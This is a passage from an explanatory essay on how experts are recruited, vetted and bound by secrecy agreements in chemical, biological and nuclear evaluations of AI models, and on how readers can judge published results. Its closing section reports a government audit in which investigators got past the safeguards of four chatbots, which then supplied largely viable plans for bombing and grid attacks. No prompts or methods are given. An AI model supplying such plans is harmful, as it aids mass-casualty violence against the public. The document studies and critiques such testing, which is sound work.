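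A dozen people can be enough when the result is far from the threshold. Anthropic would have considered its virology result notable if the biologists using Mythos Preview had made fewer than 1.8 critical mistakes on average. They averaged 4.3, and the best of the 12 made two, so more participants would probably not have changed the conclusion. The comparison with the internet-only group was weaker, because a trial with groups of 12 and 6 has 80% power only for effects of about 1.24 standard deviations or more. Anthropic found a significant difference, but significant results from small trials tend to overstate the effect.

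The red teaming is a harder case. Anthropic would treat it as a meaningful sign that a model can help with novel weapons, the most dangerous capability level it tests for, if at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, gave the model the top mark for usefulness. None did. If 13 experts were a random sample and none gave the top mark, at most about 21% of all such experts would plausibly do so (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval), which is well below a third. If there were only two chemists and neither gave the top mark, the limit would be 78%. Two experts also couldn't meet the minimum of three, even if both gave the top mark.

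### Secrecy, cost and scarcity

Secrecy explains some of these numbers but probably not most. Liu and colleagues checked their experts' work partly with screenshots from Upwork, a freelancing platform. At $200 each, the 34 submissions they scored would have cost about $6,800 in fees, and a panel ten times as large about $70,000. Cai and colleagues let their experts work remotely and made screen recording optional. They had experts do only three of the nine tasks, citing limited resources.

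Tests that involve no weapons secrets can have small panels too. *TasteVal* (2026), which measures judgement in AI research, took its human baselines from 24 researchers, with at least two per task. The organisers paid each researcher for 4 to 16 hours of background reading before the task. The baseline for each task is the best human attempt, which tends to improve as more people try.

Larger panels are possible when skills are common and tasks are harmless. *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of office work, used 256 consultants, bankers, lawyers and other professionals from the recruiter Mercor.

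Anthropic's trials are harder to classify because it doesn't explain their size. The 28 participants in the three main virology groups worked for up to 448 hours in total. At a hypothetical $150 an hour, doubling the groups would cost at most about $67,000, a small amount for Anthropic. Participants with Mythos Preview used a helpful-only version, so Anthropic had reason to limit their number. It also had a schedule to meet, and it ran the red teaming and the trials on an earlier version of the model because they take longer than automated tests.

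*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work on the resources that frequent red teaming requires and the difficulty of recruiting participants and achieving enough statistical power. For chemical weapons, recruitment is hard to separate from secrecy. Anthropic's two chemistry experts had extensive defensive experience with chemical weapons synthesis, and most people with that experience got it in government programmes. Higher fees might attract a few more of them, but training new ones takes time.

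A bigger budget could probably have doubled the size of most of the biology panels in the table within weeks. It would do much less for chemistry and almost nothing for nuclear weapon design.

### Who remains in the pool

The experts are not a random sample, although the calculations above assume they are. A larger panel recruited in the same way will have the same biases.

*SciPredict* (2026), a benchmark on predicting the outcomes of experiments, reports that a third of the people who took its baseline came from the United States, 17.9% from Argentina and 15.4% from the United Kingdom, with others from Mexico and Colombia. These percentages fit a group of 39, so a US-only rule would have left about 13 people. It isn't clear whether their baseline would have been higher or lower. But in a narrow field the leading laboratory may be in another country, and a US-only rule would then exclude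 the people most likely to notice what a model got right.

Experts' career backgrounds also matter. University scientists know the published literature, while industrial chemists know how to make a process work at scale, which papers often leave out. Many companies restrict outside work, so industrial chemists are probably underrepresented. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, illustrates good practice with an invented panel of 15 experts. Even on this panel, 13 experts are based in the United States and few have direct experience of weapons development, and the example report lists both limitations.

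Someone who needs publications for a promotion, or who distrusts AI companies, is less likely to sign a broad secrecy agreement, while former officials are used to such terms. The effect on the ratings could go either way, because people who volunteer for biosecurity work may also be unusually worried about biological threats. An organiser could easily check by asking people who refuse to sign to answer ten harmless questions without an agreement. If their scores and opinions resemble those of the people who signed, the agreement probably isn't distorting the results much.

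The definition of an expert also changes the result. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that evaluations may use the word for anyone with a relevant PhD or for someone with decades of experience, and sometimes don't define it. On one of Cai and colleagues' tasks, the seven experts with the preferred qualifications averaged 0.94, and the four with only the minimum averaged 0.72. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.86, which matches the average of all eleven but is below the average of the seven.

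A shortage of the best experts can bias different kinds of test in opposite directions. If they are too busy to take the test that sets the human baseline, the human score is too low and the model looks more dangerous than it is. If they are too busy to join a red team, the remaining testers may miss a correct and dangerous answer, which makes the model look safer than it is.

### The same people in several roles

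A small field tends to reuse the same people. SecureBio, for example, developed the Virology Capabilities Test as well as the tests by Liu and colleagues and Cai and colleagues, and it helped run the trial by Zhang and colleagues. Anthropic and OpenAI both use its tests, and it assesses unreleased models, most recently GPT-5.6 Sol. Two of its researchers, Samira Nedungadi and Seth Donoughe, co-wrote the STREAM reporting standard.

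Companies' reliance on SecureBio is partly a sign of its competence, and SecureBio says it follows published principles to keep its assessments independent. But if two companies report that their models beat the experts on the same SecureBio test, both results rely on the same expert baseline. A mistaken assumption about which skills matter for an attack could appear in the questions, the marking scheme and the advice on how to report the results.

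Shared training also makes experts' opinions less independent. If the errors of *n* graders have a pairwise correlation of *r*, their average is only as informative as that of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent graders. With 12 graders and a hypothetical correlation of 0.2, the average is only as informative as that of 3.75 independent graders.

Experts who are new to a set of tasks find mistakes that its writers and reviewers miss. In *APEX-Agents*, experts who had neither written nor reviewed the tasks worked through 96 of them from scratch, and the organisers found a minor problem in about 10%. If every available expert has already served as a writer or grader, no one is left to do this check. In the Beam trial, one expert graded every plan against the marking scheme, and without a second grader the trial couldn't measure how much the scores depended on that person. Eight of the ten participants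 in one group and nine of the ten in the other scored zero, so a different judgement on two or three plans could have reversed the comparison.

### Developers outside the United States and Britain

Biology is the easier field for developers outside the United States to staff, because most countries with an AI industry also have virologists. The *SciPredict* panel shows that organisers can recruit scientists across several continents when the material is harmless. For sensitive material, a developer in Paris or Seoul would need its own vetting and secure site. An American expert might also need an export licence before sending the developer controlled information.

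Testing models for nuclear risks is much harder. France has weapons scientists who could in principle test a French model. Germany and South Korea have no nuclear weapons, so their developers would have to ask a foreign government to run the tests. That government would then learn about an unreleased model and might refuse to explain its findings. China has weapons scientists, but no public account comparable to that of NNSA's work with Anthropic appears to exist for Chinese models.

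When Epoch AI looked at eight companies in mid-2025, it found no published information on biological risk testing from Mistral in France, Alibaba and DeepSeek in China, or xAI. Because xAI is American, nationality was not the only reason. Some of the four may have published more since.

American evaluators can fill part of the gap when a developer publishes its model's weights, since anyone can then run the model. Liu and colleagues tested two such models from Chinese companies. But by the time outsiders can run these tests, other people have copies that the developer can't recall, whatever the tests find. A shortage of testers before release therefore matters most for developers that publish weights, because their release decisions are the hardest to reverse.

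### Shared panels

A government institute or nonprofit could vet a group of experts once and lend them to several developers, sparing each developer the cost of recruiting and, more usefully, the wait. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes something similar for governments' AI institutes, with experts given a lasting role instead of one-off consultations, and access to classified data. SecureBio is growing in this direction. Mueller and Donoughe's *2025 in Review* (2026) reports that its AI team tripled in size in 2025 and describes a move from bespoke projects towards something like an ecosystem.

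A shared panel would bring the same blind spots to every developer's evaluations. Its members would also see rival developers' unreleased models, and its membership list would be worth stealing. Replacing some members every year would help, as would having a second panel in another country grade a sample of the same answers. But both measures require more experts, and the shared panel was meant to avoid needing more.

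### Tiered access

In a tiered design, a small, strictly vetted group does both the sensitive tasks and the harmless ones, while a larger group does only the harmless ones. Because both groups do the harmless tasks, the organiser can use the larger group's results to make the estimate for the sensitive tasks more precise.

The benefit of having more people do the harmless tasks depends on the correlation *r* between people's scores on the harmless and sensitive tasks. If *n* people do both and *N* people in total do the harmless ones, the estimate is about as precise as if 1/((1 − *r*²)/*n* + *r*²/*N*) people had done the sensitive tasks. With 10 people in the inner group and 100 in total, a correlation of 0.8 gives about the precision of 24 people doing the sensitive tasks. A correlation of 0.4 gives the precision of about 12, so the other 90 people add very little.

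The organiser also has to estimate the correlation from those same ten people. An observed value of 0.8 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.34 to 0.95. Proxy tasks widen the pool, but the organiser can't determine with much confidence from this design whether they work.

Tiered access works better for reviewing arguments, where one well-informed reader can find a flaw without a large pool of experts. Anthropic gave METR (2026) non-public material for a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. The review covered the risk of AI automating research and development, not weapons, and METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. However, outside readers can't see the material and have to trust the reviewer.

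### Splitting the tasks

Splitting a long task limits what each person learns, takes less of each person's time, and can bring in experts who know only one stage.

The drawback is that no person completes the whole task. Cai and colleagues estimate an agent's success on a full protein design project by multiplying its success rates on eight separate steps. For Gemini 3 Pro, the published rates multiply to about 3%. The calculation assumes the steps are independent, and the researchers supplied the correct answers from earlier steps, so an early mistake could not affect a later one. Their human experts did only two of the eight steps and a separate planning task, so there is no human success rate for the full project to compare with the 3%.

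### Using one panel repeatedly

The last remedy is to use the same people more than once. In a crossover trial, each participant does one task with AI and a similar one without it, and half start with the AI. Comparing each person's two scores removes much of the variation between people. The smallest detectable effect becomes 2.49 × √(2(1 − *r*)/*n*), where *n* is now the total number of people and *r* is the correlation between a person's two scores.

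If each participant is tested under both conditions and their two scores have a correlation of 0.6, a trial needs about 55 people to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. If the correlation is 0.3, it needs about 97. An ordinary trial with two groups needs 276.

At the higher correlation, an organiser could run a useful trial with the 80 people left in the invented pool. She could put 55 in the trial and keep 25 to write, check and grade the tasks. She would need two sets of tasks of equal difficulty, and each participant would see twice as much sensitive material.

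The main danger is that people remember what the AI taught them. A biologist who uses the model first may apply its advice in the session without it, which would make the model look less useful than it is. If that happens often, the organiser has to discard the second sessions and compare two groups of about 27, which can detect only effects of about 0.7 or more. Because the 55 people remember what they learned, it is also hard to rerun the trial with the next model, so over several years the organiser might do better to add new people gradually. A gene therapy company has done this with a harmless design problem that Anthropic now uses to test its models. According to *Dyno Therapeutics*, a short profile of the company, 57 people from the US job market have attempted the problem since 2018. The earliest worked without the tools biologists have today, so their scores may understate what an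 expert can now do.

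## Judging the vetting behind a published result

The people who run a hazardous evaluation know which experts they turned away, what the contracts forbade and who left halfway through. A reader who has only the system card or a government summary may get two or three sentences about the experts, and cannot see the tasks. A short list of questions helps the reader judge which conclusions those sentences support.

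### Six questions to put to a report

| Question | An informative answer | What it helps a reader judge |
|---|---|---|
| Which roles did the organiser vet? | A list that covers task writers, test-takers, red teamers, graders and staff who can open the files | Risk of leaks |
| Who ran the checks, and what did they look for? | "A contractor confirmed identities and degrees, and we searched court records" | Risk of leaks, quality of the experts |
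| Whom did the conditions exclude? | The rules, and how many people applied, refused, failed and left | Whether the panel resembles the field |
| What did the NDA cover? | The clauses, including any right of the company to approve the text | Whether findings may be missing |
| Could participants dispute the account? | They read the draft and could publish a disagreement | Whether the conclusion is the experts' or the company's |
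| Who outside saw the raw results? | A named body that read the transcripts as well as the scores | Whether anyone could have caught a mistake |

The word "vetted" needs the most care because it can fairly describe different kinds of checks. OpenAI screened the nine experts who tested o1 on nuclear risks for relevant experience, while participants in its 2024 biology trial had to pass a criminal background check. Checking experience makes the ratings more credible but does little to prevent leaks, and a criminal check doesn't show whether the ratings are right. Exclusions and contracts can change the findings, so someone who only wants to know whether a model is dangerous should care more about them than about criminal checks.

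The CONSORT guidelines for clinical trials, which McCaslin and colleagues mention as a precedent for AI, are a good model for reporting exclusions. Researchers who follow them include a chart of how many people they assessed, turned away and lost during the trial. An evaluation report could give the same information in one sentence, such as "Of the 60 experts who applied, 22 did not meet the nationality rule, 11 declined the NDA, two failed the checks and 25 took part."

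Experts' accounts sometimes become public without the company's report. OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Instructions for Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, states that security experts working for AI companies documented several cases of chatbots describing steps towards a biological weapon. Software wrote the entry from press coverage, so it is more useful for finding the testers than as evidence about the models. It does not say whether the experts' contracts allowed them to talk.

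An outsider who reads transcripts might find a dangerous answer that a grader marked as harmless, but one who receives only a table of scores can check only the arithmetic. Sometimes the outsider sees more than the developer, as in the nuclear tests of Claude, where NNSA knew the answers and gave Anthropic only high-level results.

### What a missing answer shows

A card that doesn't mention background checks is weak evidence that nobody ran any. As an invented example, suppose 70% of developers check their red teamers, 80% of those developers don't mention it, and 95% of the developers who skip the checks don't mention them either. The omission would then lower the probability that a given developer ran checks from 70% to about 66%. If reporting were normal, so that only 10% of the developers who ran checks failed to mention them, the omission would lower it to about 20%. One benefit of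 a reporting standard is that it makes omissions informative.

Some omissions have good explanations. For example, a description of two chemists' careers may be enough to identify them. But nobody needs to hide how many people declined the NDA or whether the company could veto the text, so a reader should worry more when those facts are missing. The reader can also ask the company. If it declines to say whether it had a veto, that refusal is more informative than the absence of the subject from the card.

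A score can be right or wrong regardless of how fully the developer answers questions about vetting. Those answers are also the developer's own claims, so a statement that all the experts passed checks is only as reliable as the company or contractor behind it.

### What reporting standards ask for

McCaslin and colleagues developed STREAM, a reporting standard for chemistry and biology benchmarks, with 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. It asks developers to describe the people who graded answers, report how far the graders agreed, and say how participants in any human baseline were recruited. A developer without a human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison. Developers should also report notable disagreements over what the results mean, and state how long they had to interpret the results before release.

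A report can meet all of this and still describe a poor test, because STREAM covers the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the evaluation. Its main criteria do not cover uplift trials or red teaming, where vetting usually matters most, though an appendix gives preliminary guidance on uplift trials.

When details are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer give them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and include that party's attestation in the report. A reader should check what the third party says it saw, because "We reviewed the evaluation" could mean that it read 400 transcripts or attended a presentation.

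The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sorts information by who should receive it. The public gets the participants' expertise, their experience with the model, the main findings and the study's limitations. Trusted networks, which include government agencies, selected researchers, other developers and key vendors, get detailed methods and fully specified threat models. Exploitable weaknesses and private question sets go only to the few people who need them. The weaknesses can be shared more widely once the developer has fixed them, or after a set time such as 12 months.

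The Forum's advice also depends on the result. If an evaluation shows that a model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful detail private and publish only the overall level of risk. The Forum reports that some experts want more openness than usual when a developer claims that a model lacks a capability. Sparse detail is therefore more suspicious in a card that declares a model safe than in one that reports a danger.

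The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories agree to have independent outside evaluators test each severe risk. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they can't find qualified evaluators despite searching early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days. Qualified evaluators need expertise in the risk, skill in testing models and adequate information security.

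| | STREAM | Frontier Model Forum's tiers | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background checks | No item | No entry | For staff and contractors who could reach an unreleased model's parameters |
| Who took part | Graders, and people behind the human baseline | Participants' expertise and experience with the model | Why the company chose its outside evaluators |
| Nondisclosure terms | No item | No entry | Evaluators control publication of their findings, within their duties of confidentiality |
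| Disagreement | Notable disputes over interpretation | No entry | Outside evaluators' reports, where available |
| Outside access | Statement from a third party who saw withheld details | Detailed methods go to trusted networks | The EU's AI Office receives the company's report |

None of the three would lead a developer to tell the public whether anyone had vetted the virologists who used a helpful-only model. The EU's background checks are meant to prevent theft of the model's parameters, which a virologist with a login can't normally reach. The code does more about the NDA problem, because the evaluator's report can accompany the company's. However, signatories publish only a summary of their own report, with sensitive parts removed, and only when publication is necessary to deal with the risks.

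### Reading a system card

Suppose the biology and chemistry section of a card contains this invented passage:

> Twelve vetted external experts in virology and chemistry, all under nondisclosure agreements, probed a version of the model without safeguards. None found that it gave significant help beyond public sources. We shared our results with a government partner.

"Vetted" describes only the people who probed the model, so the passage does not cover anyone else who may have graded the transcripts. The word could mean that the probers' nationality was checked, or only their academic qualifications. The twelve experts reported may be only those who finished. If 15 started and the three who left had all found the model useful, a fifth of the original panel would have disagreed with the published conclusion.

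The passage also combines two fields, so the twelve experts could be ten virologists and two chemists, and two chemists can't support much of a claim about chemical weapons. "None found" is the company's summary of the experts' opinions, and an expert with reservations might not be free to correct it. The last sentence doesn't show that the government partner agreed with the conclusion, or that it received anything before the release.

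A reader can reasonably conclude that some qualified people tried the model and that the company reports no serious finding. With a few more facts the same passage would be much stronger:

> Ten virologists and two chemists took part. A contractor confirmed their identities and degrees and searched court records. Three other experts withdrew before rating the model because they lacked time. All twelve participants read this section, and one chemist thinks it understates the risk. A government institute read every transcript. It had no right to change our text, and we had no right to change its statement.

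System cards vary in how much they let readers check. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview gives panel sizes, hours and warning scores, so readers can test the company's conclusion themselves. Readers of OpenAI's card for o1 learn that the nuclear tests used no classified information, so they know what the experts could not have confirmed.

### Benchmarks that stay classified

These questions are much harder to answer when a government keeps the result itself secret. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It directs several departments to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The NSA director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", after consulting other officials. Agencies may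 share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

The order covers cyber capability, not weapons, and participation is voluntary. Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The access comes with terms on confidentiality, insider risk and nondisclosure, so the NDA mainly protects the company from the government employees who test its model.

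The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the order does not define a covered frontier model or make clear which organisations should do the technical work. The agencies had until 1 August to settle the process. The briefing warns that federal systems holding many companies' model details could attract attackers. It adds that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing.

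Even so, CAISI had published some of its assessments. In June 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials, including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to stop publishing them while agencies put the order into effect. The story, which appeared in the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said CAISI was still testing models internally, and the White House had also told it to remove its May announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. A White House spokeswoman said the whole administration was working closely together and Cairncross was doing excellent work.

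The halt removed a source readers could use to check developers' claims. CAISI does not sell the models it tests, so a published assessment that contradicted a system card would have given readers a reason to doubt the card. A secret assessment can still lead a company to delay a release or add safeguards, but outsiders won't know whether it did.

There is a serious case for keeping such results secret. Secrecy keeps the questions out of models' training data, as it does for other private tests. Foreign governments would learn from a published threshold what the NSA regards as difficult, and a developer could aim just below it. Cleared testers can use methods and software flaws that nobody could describe in public. Announcing that a model had crossed the threshold would also show thieves which one to steal. Since participation is voluntary, a company that expects bad results to become public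 might decline to take part.

These arguments are strongest for the tasks and the threshold, and weaker for facts about the process, such as whether anyone outside the NSA repeated a test or whether the developer disputed the outcome.

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, a proposal published by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, on 9 October 2026, objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check to catch errors. This is somewhat overstated, because the order requires the director to consult the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, among others, and a developer that sees its assessment could object. But consulting others is not the same as having them repeat the test, and the developer has an interest in the result.

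The Federation suggests that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres as assessors. These are private or university-run organisations, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, that work for the government under long-term agreements. They already have secure facilities and suitable staff. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal follows FedRAMP, the government's approval scheme for cloud services, except that under FedRAMP the cloud company usually hires and pays its own assessor.

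The centres would be independent of the developers but less so of the government. Of the four that the Federation names, the NSA sponsors one, the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses, and the Defense Department sponsors the others. The centres could still catch a technical mistake, but they would be in a weaker position to say that the NSA had set the threshold in the wrong place. Congress would probably get a more independent opinion from its own cleared staff, if they could read the assessments.

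The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for the trusted partners who receive models early, since the order gives none. That would make part of the vetting public without revealing any test questions.

### The GAO's tests of public chatbots

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, needed no special access for its test. In spring 2026 its investigators posed as ordinary users and tried to get help planning attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They gave two of the platforms a scenario about a mass-casualty bomb and the other two a scenario about damage to the electrical grid. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November, reports that each platform produced feasible information in less than 12 hours. Safeguards reacted on all four platforms, but the investigators got around them.

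GAO answered some of the six questions unusually well. It sought no developer's approval because it worked without the companies' knowledge. Its report names Kevin Walsh and April Gamble as authors, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) adds that GAO chose the scenarios with its internal experts, assigned the platforms to them at random and listed the versions it tested.

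The report also prints the companies' responses, so they could dispute its account there. Anthropic objected that GAO could not measure uplift without a comparison with people who lacked AI, and could not compare platforms that were given different scenarios. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that GAO agreed it had run too few trials for statistical significance or for comparisons between platforms. The small number of trials matters less for the main finding, because a single success is enough to show that safeguards can fail.

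OpenAI's objection was harder to settle. The company said the report didn't always separate what ChatGPT had supplied from what came from the investigators and outside sources. GAO confirmed that its staff had assembled the plans from the chatbots' answers, other sources and their own experience, and referred OpenAI to its methodology. An expert who judged a finished plan workable was therefore partly judging the work of GAO's investigators.

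Readers know less about those experts. Walsh told reporters that a bomb squad commander had looked at the instructions and confirmed that the device would detonate, according to Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*. Rediff's *US Report Flags ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude Over Terror Attack Risks* describes the reviewers as law enforcement officials. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, which draws on a video interview with Walsh, doesn't mention how many experts GAO consulted or how it chose or screened them. The investigators are federal employees, so they had presumably passed government background checks, but the public knows the commander's opinion only through Walsh.

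IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that GAO changed some checks for safety and did not test every instruction. GAO found mistakes in the chatbots' output, including inaccurate maps and an attack date on which no event was scheduled. It called the plans "largely viable" but did not claim that an attack would have succeeded.

Walsh described a "rigorous internal debate" over whether to publish at all. GAO withheld its prompts, its methods of getting past the safeguards and the name of the platform behind each plan, so that others could not repeat the tests. Withholding the prompts and methods does make copying harder, but withholding the names protects the public much less, since anyone could try all four chatbots in a weekend. It also spares each company from having to answer for a particular failure.

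The secrecy also kept outsiders from checking the companies' replies. OpenAI said it had rerun the requests behind 325 responses on its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and that the model generally refused more often and gave safer alternatives. The report contains no independent check of that claim. Anthropic asked GAO for any further detail it could share, so that Anthropic could reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards. GAO could privately give each company the full record of its own platform's test, which is how an unfixed weakness would be handled under the Frontier Model Forum's tiers.
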